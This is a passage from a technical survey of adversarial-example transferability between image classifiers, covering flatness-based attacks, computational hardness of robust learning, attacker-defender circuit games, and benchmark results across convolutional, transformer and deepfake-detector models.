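| Penalty during training | MNIST, r = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alignment and gradient size at the input | 73.4% | 15.7% |
| Alignment and the largest gradient nearby | 93.0% | 50.5% |

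Orthogonal gradients alone gave no protection. The other results in the table are harder to interpret because smoother members are also harder to attack individually, so only part of the gain may come from reduced transfer.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) reports that the results of Wu and colleagues and of *TRS* led researchers to fine-tune source models to be smoother before attacking them.

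### Do flat adversarial examples transfer better?

An attacker can also leave the source unchanged and look for an adversarial example in a smooth part of its loss surface. Many researchers believe that flat minima of the training loss generalize better, and the argument here is similar. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the source's, an adversarial example on a broad peak is more likely to keep a high loss than one on a narrow peak.

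The function sin(x²) illustrates this. It has peaks of height 1 at x = 1.25 and x = 2.80, but the second is much narrower. If the target's surface is shifted left by 0.2, an attacker who chose the broad peak still reaches 0.86, while one who chose the narrow peak reaches only 0.40.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient in its neighborhood tends to transfer better. Its objective is the usual loss minus a penalty for the gradient's length near x′. On 1,000 ImageNet-style images, this penalty raised the average success rate against seven unseen models by 5.3 percentage points for a plain iterated attack and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM.

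The full attack, PGN, averages gradients over 20 random points around x′ at each step. The table compares it with other attacks computed on Inception-v3 with r = 16/255.

| Attack | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.0% | 10.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 74.8% | 25.0% |
| RAP | 84.5% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 90.6% | 45.3% |

RAP also seeks flat regions. VMI-FGSM doesn't penalize the gradient, but like PGN it uses 20 random neighbors per step, and it did far better than MI-FGSM. Some of PGN's lead over MI-FGSM may therefore come from averaging, which Wu and colleagues had shown helps by itself. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) acknowledges that its own supporting experiments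 also lack one.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute that flatness is enough. They define D as the target's loss minus the source's loss and bound the average of D² at the altered input by the sum of three components:

- how much the models' losses and loss gradients differ on the original inputs;
- the squared length of the source's gradient at x′;
- the size of the source's second derivatives at x′.

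The last two are multiplied by the squared length of the perturbation. The theorem requires a small perturbation, a source built from ReLU layers, and a source loss at x′ at least as high as the target's. It also requires conditions on the distribution of images.

Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the length of the gradient at x′. But a point can have a short gradient and large second derivatives, so minimizing the gradient's length does not minimize the bound. In their illustration, sin(x²), the gradient is zero at both peaks, but the second derivative is about −6 at one and −31 at the other.

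This is a sound objection to measuring flatness by the gradient at a single point. It applies much less to the attack by Ge and colleagues, which penalizes the gradient at random points near x′ and so also discourages sharp curvature. Fan and colleagues describe that attack as penalizing only the gradient at x′, but their own attack, TPA, uses a very similar penalty on the average gradient length in a neighborhood. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) measures curvature directly, using the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates.

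The reasoning also has a gap. An upper bound on the difference between two losses may be large when the difference itself is small, so failing to minimize the bound doesn't show that an attack will transfer badly. The altered 3s and 7s are an example of bad transfer. Attacks computed on the linear classifier didn't transfer to the quadratic classifier, even though the linear classifier's score has no curvature anywhere.

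In Fan and colleagues' tests on 10,000 ImageNet images, TPA attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reached 82.3%, so an attack can transfer well without aiming for flatness. Their main comparison didn't include PGN, so it doesn't show whether TPA's neighborhood penalty improves on the one Ge and colleagues had already used.

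Flatness has a more limited role in the bound of Zheng and colleagues, where it lowers only the part that concerns the source population and leaves the discrepancy between sources and targets unchanged. An attacker whose sources differ greatly from the targets therefore can't compensate by finding a flatter point. The bound also gives no guarantee to an attacker who has only one source model.

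## When the attacker and the defender have limited computation

Most of the theorems so far put no limit on computing time. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than an ordinary learner, but it has to solve RERM exactly. With limited computation, a defender may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists, and an attacker may be unable to find an error within her reach.

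### Few examples, too much computation

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were easy to attack. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or learning one takes too much data, or the data are sufficient but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They proved that the third is possible by constructing a task where learning a robust classifier is intractable despite sufficient data.

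The construction hides the difference between two classes in a few directions of a d-dimensional space. In every other direction, both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. In a small version with one hidden direction, the first class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often along that direction. The second takes the value 0 two thirds of the time, and −√3 and √3 one sixth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. A classifier that knows the direction can still separate them perfectly, even if an attacker moves every input by 0.36. The full construction matches many more moments, uses several hidden directions and blurs the values slightly.

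About d examples are enough to identify the directions, because the number of candidates is at most exponential in d and the sample size needed for a finite class grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. Searching through the candidates is the hard part. Bubeck and colleagues considered algorithms that use *statistical queries*, which return the average of some function over the data with a small error. Gradient descent and most other known learning methods fit this description. Each query gives useful information about only a tiny fraction of the candidates, so such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d.

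At this point ordinary learning is as hard as robust learning. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues added one coordinate that equals 0 in the first class and a small number ρ in the second. An ordinary learner can get the label from this coordinate alone. An attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference between the classes there, so the classifier has only the hidden directions to use.

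The proof doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbor classification, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. It also doesn't apply to natural data, a case they consider the most important open problem.

### Hardness from cryptography

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the hidden directions with a standard cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the factors of a certain large number. A classifier that contains the factors can tell the two classes apart, but no efficient learner can find the factors. The paper stated that this classifier could be efficient and robust to changes about as large as the inputs.

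*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) pointed out a gap in that claim. The known classifier undoes an attack by trying every set of bits that the attacker might have flipped. A string of 1,000 bits has about 170 million such sets for up to three flips, but about 3 × 10²³ for ten. Whether an efficient classifier can withstand more than a constant number of flips on this task is an open problem in number theory.

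They repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that anyone can recover it after limited tampering. It also uses a *pseudorandom function*, a function with a secret key whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. An input is built in three steps:

1. Draw a random string x and compute the function's output bit for x.
2. Encode x together with that bit for the first class, or with the opposite bit for the second.
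3. Put the class label in front, unencoded.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit. A robust classifier that has the key decodes the rest and checks whether the bit matches x, which works even if an attacker changes an eighth of the string. A learner without the key can only guess once the attacker has overwritten the first bit. If the keyed function is replaced with one that no efficient algorithm can compute, a robust classifier still exists, but nobody can run it in reasonable time.

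Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one, the task yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert and is the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if image classification produced cryptography, so they suspect that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks. Their guess is reasonable, but the converse uses a strong definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attack must defeat every efficiently learned classifier. It doesn't rule out a natural task where every such classifier can be defeated, but by different attacks.

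### Robust learning on Gaussian data

For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, robustness can require little extra computation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers classifiers for which a random input lies within distance r of the decision boundary with probability at most K·r, for every r. For half-spaces, K is about 0.8. The standard way to learn such a class is to fit a polynomial to the labels and apply a threshold. Getting within ε of the lowest error in the class this way takes time of about d^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. But the resulting classifier may have a far more convoluted boundary than any member of the class, so an attacker can push many more inputs across it.

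Computing how much the polynomial varies within distance r of each example is NP-hard, which makes it hard to penalize that variation directly. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, and require Q to rise with a at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. Then, for any point x′ within distance r of x, Q(x′, 0) lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). The learner can therefore keep the variation small by keeping these two bounds close together, which is a convex problem. The algorithm enforces the requirement on Q only approximately and smooths the polynomial to compensate.

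The classifier it returns has an error within ε of the lowest in the class, and the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times K·r. If K·r is no larger than about ε, the running time is the same as for the standard method, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 100, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula still gives 10²⁰⁰ steps. Lower bounds for statistical queries suggest that learning the class takes about this many steps even without the robustness requirement. The theorem doesn't apply to the hidden-direction task because that task's inputs aren't Gaussian in the hidden directions.

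### A game between programs of limited size

An attacker's computing time is limited too, which can help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defined robust learning as a game against attackers from a restricted class. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) describe how the 2019 paper uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce in reasonable time. The resulting classifiers withstand every polynomial-time attacker, although an attacker with unlimited time can defeat any classifier on the same task.

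Gluch and colleagues limit both sides and ask when a single attack defeats every defender of a given size. They model each side as a circuit whose size is its number of logic gates, a rough measure of running time. Both sides know the general task but not the particular distribution and labeling rule, which are chosen at random before play begins. Otherwise, a circuit could store the right answers. Each side can draw labeled examples.

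There are two versions of the game:

| | Transferable attack | Adversarial defense |
|---|---|---|
| First move | The attacker sends an input | The defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs |
| Second move | The defender labels the input and decides whether to flag it | The attacker studies both and sends an input |
| The first mover succeeds if | every defender of limited size often gets the label wrong and flags the input about as often as an ordinary one | the classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs, and every attacker of limited size either seldom fools it or noticeably changes the rate of flags |

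The defender in the right-hand column may keep private some of the random bits that the flagging rule uses. The attacker in the left-hand column never sees a model, so she knows only the size of the defenders her input has to work against.

Neither version has a perturbation set, so the attacker may send any input. This is why an attack must also be hard to tell from ordinary inputs. Otherwise the attacker could send an input that never occurs naturally and whose correct label no small circuit can compute. Every defender would mislabel it, but any defender could also recognize it and refuse to answer. Forwarding an ordinary input would avoid suspicion but cause few errors. The task is difficult only because the attacker must cause errors and avoid suspicion with the same inputs.

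The absence of a transferable attack doesn't immediately imply a defense. It means that for every attacker, some defender withstands her, but that defender may differ from one attacker to the next, whereas a defense must withstand all attackers. The two orders of play in the adversarial example game differ in the same way, and here too a minimax theorem lets us derive the second statement from the first.

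### An attack or a defense

Let S now stand for a number of gates. Gluch and colleagues proved that if circuits of size about √S/log S can learn a classification task, at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size on the order of S that works against all defenders of size about √S/log S;
- an adversarial defense of size on the order of S that works against all attackers of size about √S/log S.

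The second size assumes that evaluating the published classifier takes at most about S gates. For a task learnable to 1% error with 99% confidence, one version of the theorem guarantees that the attack makes every small defender err at least 10% of the time and changes the rate of flags by less than one percentage point. It also guarantees that, against the defense, a small attacker either fools the classifier less than 25% of the time or changes the rate of flags by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of ordinary inputs, an operator would need on the order of 400 million inputs to notice a change of 0.005 percentage points.

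The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, with these numbers and small approximation errors left out of the payoff.

1. List every attacker and every defender of size about √S/log S. There are finitely many of each.
2. For each pair, let the defender's payoff be P[correct label]/0.9 plus the difference in flag rates divided by 0.01. The defender may choose in advance whether more flags or fewer flags count in its favor.
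3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value when both sides may choose their circuits at random.
4. If the value is below 1, the attacker has a random mixture of circuits that keeps the payoff below 1 against every small defender. Each term must then be below 1 too, so the defender is right less than 90% of the time and the flag rates differ by less than 0.01. The mixture is a transferable attack.
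5. If the value is at least 1, the defender has a mixture that does well against every small attacker. The defender trains an ordinary classifier f, publishes it, and uses the mixture to check inputs. A private coin flip decides whether to flag an input when the mixture would flag it, or when the mixture's label disagrees with f.

The disagreement check in step 5 works because two correct labels must be equal. If the mixture's own flags don't reveal an attack, the mixture's error on the attacked inputs is at most 11.8%. An attack that fools f at least 25% of the time then makes f and the mixture disagree on at least 13.2% of the attacked inputs. They disagree on at most 12.9% of ordinary inputs, so the attack raises the rate of flags.

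In step 5, the attacker sees f before she moves, but the attackers in the list do not. The proof handles this difference by letting an attacker train a classifier herself, so the task must be learnable within the smaller of the two sizes.

The difference between √S and S comes from turning a mixture into one circuit. An optimal mixture might contain an astronomical number of circuits, but a random sample of them does nearly as well. The argument is the same as for finite hypothesis classes, with the sampled attackers as training examples and the possible defenders as hypotheses, so the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of defenders. There are roughly 2^(s·log s) circuits of size s, so about s·log s sampled circuits are enough. Each has size s, so the combined circuit has size about s², up to logarithmic factors. Against opponents with a million gates, it needs on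 the order of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ gates, ignoring constants.

### What "exists" means

The theorem proves that a suitable attack or defense circuit exists for a given input length, but it gives no efficient way to find one, so it doesn't provide a usable attack or defense. Even for circuits of only 1,000 gates, each side has about 2^10,000 strategies. Whether an attack or a defense exists may also change with the input length. The theorem guarantees only that one of the two exists for at least half of all lengths, in a limiting sense that allows this share to fluctuate.

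Gluch and colleagues regard the result as good news either way, since a defender either has a defense or knows that trying harder with the same resources is pointless. But a defender can't learn from the theorem which case applies. The theorem also implies little about two sides with equal resources, which is closer to the situation when an attack on one image classifier transfers to another of similar size.

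Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) had earlier proved, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, that every learnable classification task has a defense, a transferable attack or, as a third possibility, a *watermark*. A watermark is a hidden weakness that a model's owner plants during training. Others with limited resources can neither remove it nor recognize the inputs that trigger it, so the owner can use it to prove that a copied model is hers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss show that such watermarks can be converted into transferable attacks, but weak ones. For attacks that cause 10% errors, the conversion allows flag rates to differ by up to 80 percentage points, compared with one point in the direct proof.

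*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* gives the rule of thumb that if a defense exists against an attacker with computing budget T, a budget of about T² is enough for it. The paper also treats the failure of a procedure with budget T² as evidence for a transferable attack. This evidence is weak because the theorem concerns the best circuit of that size, and most procedures perform worse than that circuit.

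### Boundary points on a circle

Głuch and colleagues started from an easy task to show that transferable attacks exist. Inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the center divides them into two classes. An attacker who learns the line from about 1/ε examples has an error of about ε. She then sends a point close to her estimate of the boundary, where other classifiers are also likely to be wrong.

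On its own, this attack is easy to detect, because a defender can see that the point is close to the boundary. The construction encrypts half of all inputs with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. For an encrypted point, a correct answer is an encryption of its label. A defender can run a classifier on the encrypted point and return an encrypted label, but can't tell where the point lies. The attacker sends her boundary point encrypted half of the time and an ordinary unencrypted point otherwise, to match the natural proportion of encrypted inputs.

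Suppose ε = 0.01 and the defender has a budget of about 1/ε², a hundred times the attacker's. The defender still errs on at least about 0.1% of ordinary points. Those errors lie in the narrow boundary zone from which the attacker draws, where the defender gets about 10% of the points wrong. The attacker draws from this zone only half of the time, so the defender errs on about 5% of her inputs, fifty times the ordinary rate. The full construction sends a batch of inputs instead of one. The attack works even though the attacker has fewer resources than the defender. However, the theorem about classification does not cover this task, because an encrypted label has many valid forms.

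Gluch and colleagues later found a simpler construction that is a classification task and needs only ordinary public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. A natural input contains the public key, a random bit and an encryption of the same bit. Its label is the bit that was encrypted, so a classifier can read the label from the visible bit. The attacker instead draws the visible bit and the encrypted bit independently. Any efficient defender is then wrong about half the time and can't detect a mismatch without breaking the encryption. The visible bit plays the same role as the extra coordinate in Bubeck and colleagues' construction.

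The same device can add a transferable attack to any classification task. It appends an encryption of 0 to every natural input and flips the correct label if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, but an attacker can append an encryption of a random bit instead. The vulnerability is somewhat artificial because the errors depend on labels for inputs that never occur naturally.

Transferable attacks do require some form of cryptographic hardness, however. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves that, at least when the attacker is no larger than the defenders, any task with a transferable attack yields two distributions that are easy to sample and far apart but that circuits of the defenders' size can't distinguish. It also proves that a class of bounded VC dimension always has a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computation, as in the circle task without encryption.

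Thresholds show how such a defense works. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, the largest training example with label 0 is 498, and the smallest with label 1 is 505. Only the six numbers from 499 to 504 could have either label, so a classifier consistent with the data can't be wrong anywhere else. By flagging those six, the defender catches every successful attack and flags only 0.6% of uniformly random inputs.

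### Tasks with many correct answers

The proof of the dichotomy fails when an input has several valid answers, because two answers can then differ without either being wrong. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed such a task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defense when one side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

Each input in this task records a certified amount of step-by-step computation, and a valid answer must extend that computation. An attacker with the published model feeds its answers back to it until it fails, which must happen once the computation exceeds what the defender could do in training. Encryption hides from the model how far an input has progressed. But a defender who may compute after receiving the input can continue the computation from where the input stops. With a training budget of S, about √S further steps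 are enough, up to factors polynomial in the input length. An attacker can therefore defeat every published model of limited size, but no single attack defeats the defenders who compute their answers after receiving the input.

For classification, this kind of extra computation can't produce the same separation, because the defender can include it in the flagging rule and flag any input where the result disagrees with the published classifier. It is an open question whether every classification task still has an attack or a defense when the advantage is less than quadratic.

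## Success rates measured across models

The formulations so far attribute transfer to how often two classifiers disagree, how well their gradients align, which population of models the target comes from, or which hypothesis class it belongs to. Experiments that try one attack on many models could help distinguish these explanations, but few measure these factors directly. Most compare the success rate with a proxy, such as whether two networks have the same architecture.

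### How much the protocol decides

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had tested transfer attacks under different conditions and often compared them with weak baselines. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of r = 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the usual source, and they computed success rates over all altered images. Under these equal conditions, some later methods lost their advantage. MI-FGSM, the iterated attack with momentum, had an average success rate of 38.3% over thirteen models. PC-I-FGSM, which adds a prediction step, had the same average, and AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one, averaged 36.3%.

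Including the source model, ResNet-50, in these averages favors attacks that are strong against it. FGSM averages 30.3% and its ten-step version 27.7%. Over the seven ordinary networks other than ResNet-50, the averages are 28.5% and 19.6%. The ten-step attack fools ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for FGSM, and including this result hides most of the ten-step attack's poorer transfer to other networks.

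The choice of targets can even reverse a ranking. PI-FGSM, which spreads part of each pixel's change onto neighboring pixels, beats VMI-FGSM on VGG-16 but does much worse on two transformers:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 74.9% | 16.3% | 20.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% |

The thirteen models are a sensible selection but not a random sample from any model distribution Q. A list with more convolutional networks would favor different attacks.

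*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that the usual budget is also too generous. It tested attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 on three other ordinary networks, using 500 images that every model under comparison classified correctly before the attack. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) requires only the target model to classify the images correctly. The OPS attack transforms the image while computing the gradient.

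| Aim and budget | Plain PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, r = 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, r = 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| One chosen wrong label, r = 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The paper's explanation is that a large perturbation may damage an image so much that many models err, even if they share no particular weakness. That is plausible, but a small budget also makes shared weaknesses harder to exploit. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, as it was in the experiments on network traffic.

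### Which source for which target

The choice of source model can affect transfer success more than the choice of attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested this with 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training fakes. Each detector served as both source and target, giving 3,540 ordered pairs per attack.

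Two attacks altered 2,000 fake images, with r = 8/255, so that the source detector would label them authentic. One was a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The other, CW-EOT, averages over small random rotations, shifts and noise, and is designed to make the source misclassify each image by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the source detector. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the fakes that the target had caught before the attack, and CW-EOT on 19.5%.

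To isolate one kind of similarity, the study compared source and target pairs that shared that characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding their other characteristics fixed. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
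| Architecture family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

An attacker who uses AutoAttack therefore gains most from knowing the target's architecture, while one who uses CW-EOT gains more from knowing its pretraining. The study varied these characteristics directly, and knowing each one narrows the class or population that the target could belong to. No single similarity score for a pair of models, such as the angle between their gradients, could explain both columns, because the pairs are the same and only the attack differs.

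The researchers chose every combination themselves, so the differences are unlikely to result from which models happened to be available. The mechanism is still unknown. The researchers suggest that a shared architecture produces similar local decision boundaries and that shared data produce similar features, but they measured neither gradients nor representations. The two attacks differ in both averaging and margin, and either difference could have changed the pattern. The researchers trained each combination only once. Many detectors were also weak. On mixed fakes, the average area under the ROC curve was 75.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

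An attacker with the whole collection of detectors can succeed far more often than the average rates. AutoAttack's rate rises from 7.2% to 91.9% if a fake counts as a success when at least one of the versions altered using other detectors fools the target. The number of attempts alone could explain this increase, since 59 independent attempts at 7.2% each would succeed at least once 98.8% of the time. With both attacks, but without source detectors that share the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes, the rate is 64.5%. These rates require an attacker who can submit many versions or learn which one worked, whereas transferability error concerns a single altered input.

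The attack in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* transferred better to other ResNets than to Vision Transformers. It used a ResNet-18 as the source model to alter 9,085 CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty on the size of the change instead of a fixed budget. Of the altered images that the source misclassified, four other ResNet-18s also misclassified 82% to 91%, and four Vision Transformers misclassified 73% to 81%. When the source and target were both wrong, their wrong labels differed 37% to 48% of the time for ResNets and 54% to 57% for transformers.

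We can calculate a baseline for these percentages from the published accuracies. The other ResNets misclassified 35% to 46% of the 6,749 altered images that did not fool the source, and the transformers misclassified 30% to 40%. The targets thus made many errors on the altered images in general, and especially on those that fooled the source. Some of the errors were not caused by the attack, since one transformer misclassified 22% of the unaltered images.

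This experiment used no transformers as sources, so it can't show whether transformers resisted the perturbations because they differ from ResNets or because such perturbations work less well on transformers whatever the source model. The comparison of wrong labels measures disagreement directly, but on altered images, while the theorem about shared perturbations uses disagreement on unaltered ones.

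### Transfer among adversarially trained classifiers

How a network was trained can matter more than its architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports PGD attacks at r = 4/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Only 0.4% of the attacks transferred from the ordinary network to the robust one, and 5.6% transferred in the other direction.

The paper then tested attacks made against each of four adversarially trained classifiers on all four, with the same perturbation budget and again with 500 images that every model classified correctly. The diagonal of the table gives the success rates of direct attacks, which are tested on the same model they were made against.

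| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The average transfer rate is 5.8%, about twice the 2.8% for PGD attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary networks. The paper bases its case for shared vulnerability more on the normalized rate, which divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. For example, the normalized rate from Swin-B to ViT-B is 13.6/42.0, or 32%. The average over the twelve pairs is 18%. Direct PGD attacks on ordinary networks nearly always succeed, so normalizing barely changes the 2.8% transfer rate.

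Robust classifiers therefore seem to share a larger part of their remaining weaknesses. But the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, overstates the result for these four, since about 6% of the altered images would succeed against any one of them. OPS, a specialized transfer attack, did far better than PGD on ordinary networks but averaged only 5.9% here, almost no improvement over PGD.

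To look for a cause, the paper compared *adversarial sensitivity maps*. A map records the sign of the loss gradient, as +1 or −1, at each pixel value where the gradient is large enough, and 0 elsewhere. The similarity of two classifiers is the average cosine between their maps. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, 0, +1) agree on two values, and each has length √3, so their cosine is 2/3. This is a direct but coarse measure of gradient alignment. It suits an ℓ∞ attacker, who uses only the signs of the gradient.

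Similarity was close to zero whenever a pair included an ordinary classifier, and positive for every pair of robust ones. The normalized transfer rates followed the same pattern. However, this mostly compares two groups of pairs, which also differ in everything else that adversarial training changes.

The paper's results at the larger budget, r = 16/255, show that low similarity does not prevent transfer. PGD attacks computed on the robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks 68% to 96% of the time, although the maps of robust and ordinary classifiers show almost no similarity. A very small alignment may be enough at that budget in 150,000 dimensions, or the perturbation may have damaged the images.

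Attacks transferred much better between defenses that clean an image before classification. The paper tested eight such purifiers, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, with attacks computed using a ninth, a fast diffusion model. At r = 4/255, these attacks succeeded on 58% to 96% of images, depending on the purifier, while PGD attacks computed without a purifier succeeded on 5% to 33%.

All these systems use the same classifier, which presumably helps the attack transfer between them. A shared classifier isn't enough, because attacks computed through a simple averaging filter and the same classifier fooled one of the diffusion purifiers only 7.4% of the time. Pairing each purifier with a different classifier would show how much of the transfer comes from the purifiers themselves.

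### Classifiers with hand-made features

An attacker may prepare for a neural network when the target is another kind of classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and tested the altered images on classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which count the directions of edges in small cells of the image. Accuracy fell for every classifier, although such coarse counts might have been expected to filter out small perturbations.

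Hsain and colleagues apparently tested the HOG classifiers on altered versions of the training images, so the comparison with cross-validation accuracy on held-out images is important. The table gives accuracies over all images for one HOG setting, with r = 4/255.

| Classifier | Held-out images | Fitted images | Fitted images, FGSM | Fitted images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
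| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| SVM with curved boundary | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The last classifier lost 43 percentage points under FGSM, but this only lowered its accuracy to about what it was on new images. It had memorized many training images, and any change to them, even a random one, might have undone the memorization. The linear SVM gives better evidence because it had memorized almost nothing, and its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%.

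FGSM did more damage than PGD for all four classifiers in all eight HOG settings. The order was the same for AlexNet, a neural network, whose accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% under FGSM and 83% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues describe the HOG result as a reversal of the usual order, and suggest that PGD exploits details of VGG-16 that don't survive the feature extraction. FGSM also did more damage than its ten-step version on all seven unseen ordinary networks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The reversal therefore seems common when a simple iterated attack is transferred, whatever features the target uses, which fits the idea that such attacks overfit a single source model.

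An attack that is optimal against a class of networks has no guarantee against a classifier outside that class, but in this study some of its effect carried over to such a classifier. The study used one source and one data set without repeated runs. It measured changes in accuracy, so it doesn't show what the two kinds of classifier have in common.

### Does similarity between networks predict transfer?

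If similar networks share adversarial examples, a defender could estimate a new network's exposure by comparing it with known ones. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried this with 20 convolutional networks and 14 attack variants. They measured similarity with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which takes a layer from each network and tabulates how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. It then compares the two networks' tables on a scale from 0 to 1.

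Similarity did not correlate consistently with transfer across source networks for any attack tested. One reason may be that the similarity scores varied little, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. However, a decision tree that was also given the number of layers in each network predicted the success of black-box attacks and of a family of attacks by Carlini and Wagner, with a mean squared error close to zero.

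The tree's success in predicting transfer rates for those attacks means little, because the rates barely varied. They averaged 92% to 94%, with standard deviations of about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of only about 0.001. The tree did less well on untargeted PGD, where the standard deviation was 19 points and a prediction would have been useful.

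The study's success rates are hard to interpret. Targeted PGD transferred 75% of the time and untargeted PGD only 46%, although the targeted task is harder. Most attacks even had a higher success rate on other networks than the 87% average for direct attacks. AlexNet, a simple network, was the best source for 8 of the 14 attacks, which supports earlier advice to use simple networks as sources.

CKA may also be the wrong quantity. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, construct two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first maps an input x to an internal representation φ(x) and outputs the score

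f(x) = w·φ(x).

The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so its score is also w·φ(x) for every x. The two networks therefore have identical input gradients, and any altered input has the same effect on both.

Now suppose someone could add a vector t directly to the internal representation. The first network's score would change by w·t and the second's by w·(Qt). Let w = (3, 4) and t = (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the first score by 5:

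| Second network's representation | Change in its score |
|---|---|
| Same as the first (Q leaves vectors unchanged) | −5 |
| Coordinates swapped | −4.8 |
| Rotated by a quarter turn | 0 |
| Signs reversed | +5 |

Gupta and colleagues state that the harm is equal if and only if wᵀQ = wᵀ. This is correct if the harm must be equal for every t, but a particular t can do equal harm even when wᵀQ ≠ wᵀ. For example, swapping the coordinates changes w from (3, 4) to (4, 3) but leaves t = (1, 1) unchanged.

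If t is the best attack on the first network and the rotation is random in H dimensions, the ratio of the second network's change to the first's is the cosine of a random angle, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. With H = 512, the standard deviation is 0.044, and the chance of a ratio above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than one in 10,000. The best internal attack on one network is therefore almost useless against the other, even though the two networks are the same classifier.

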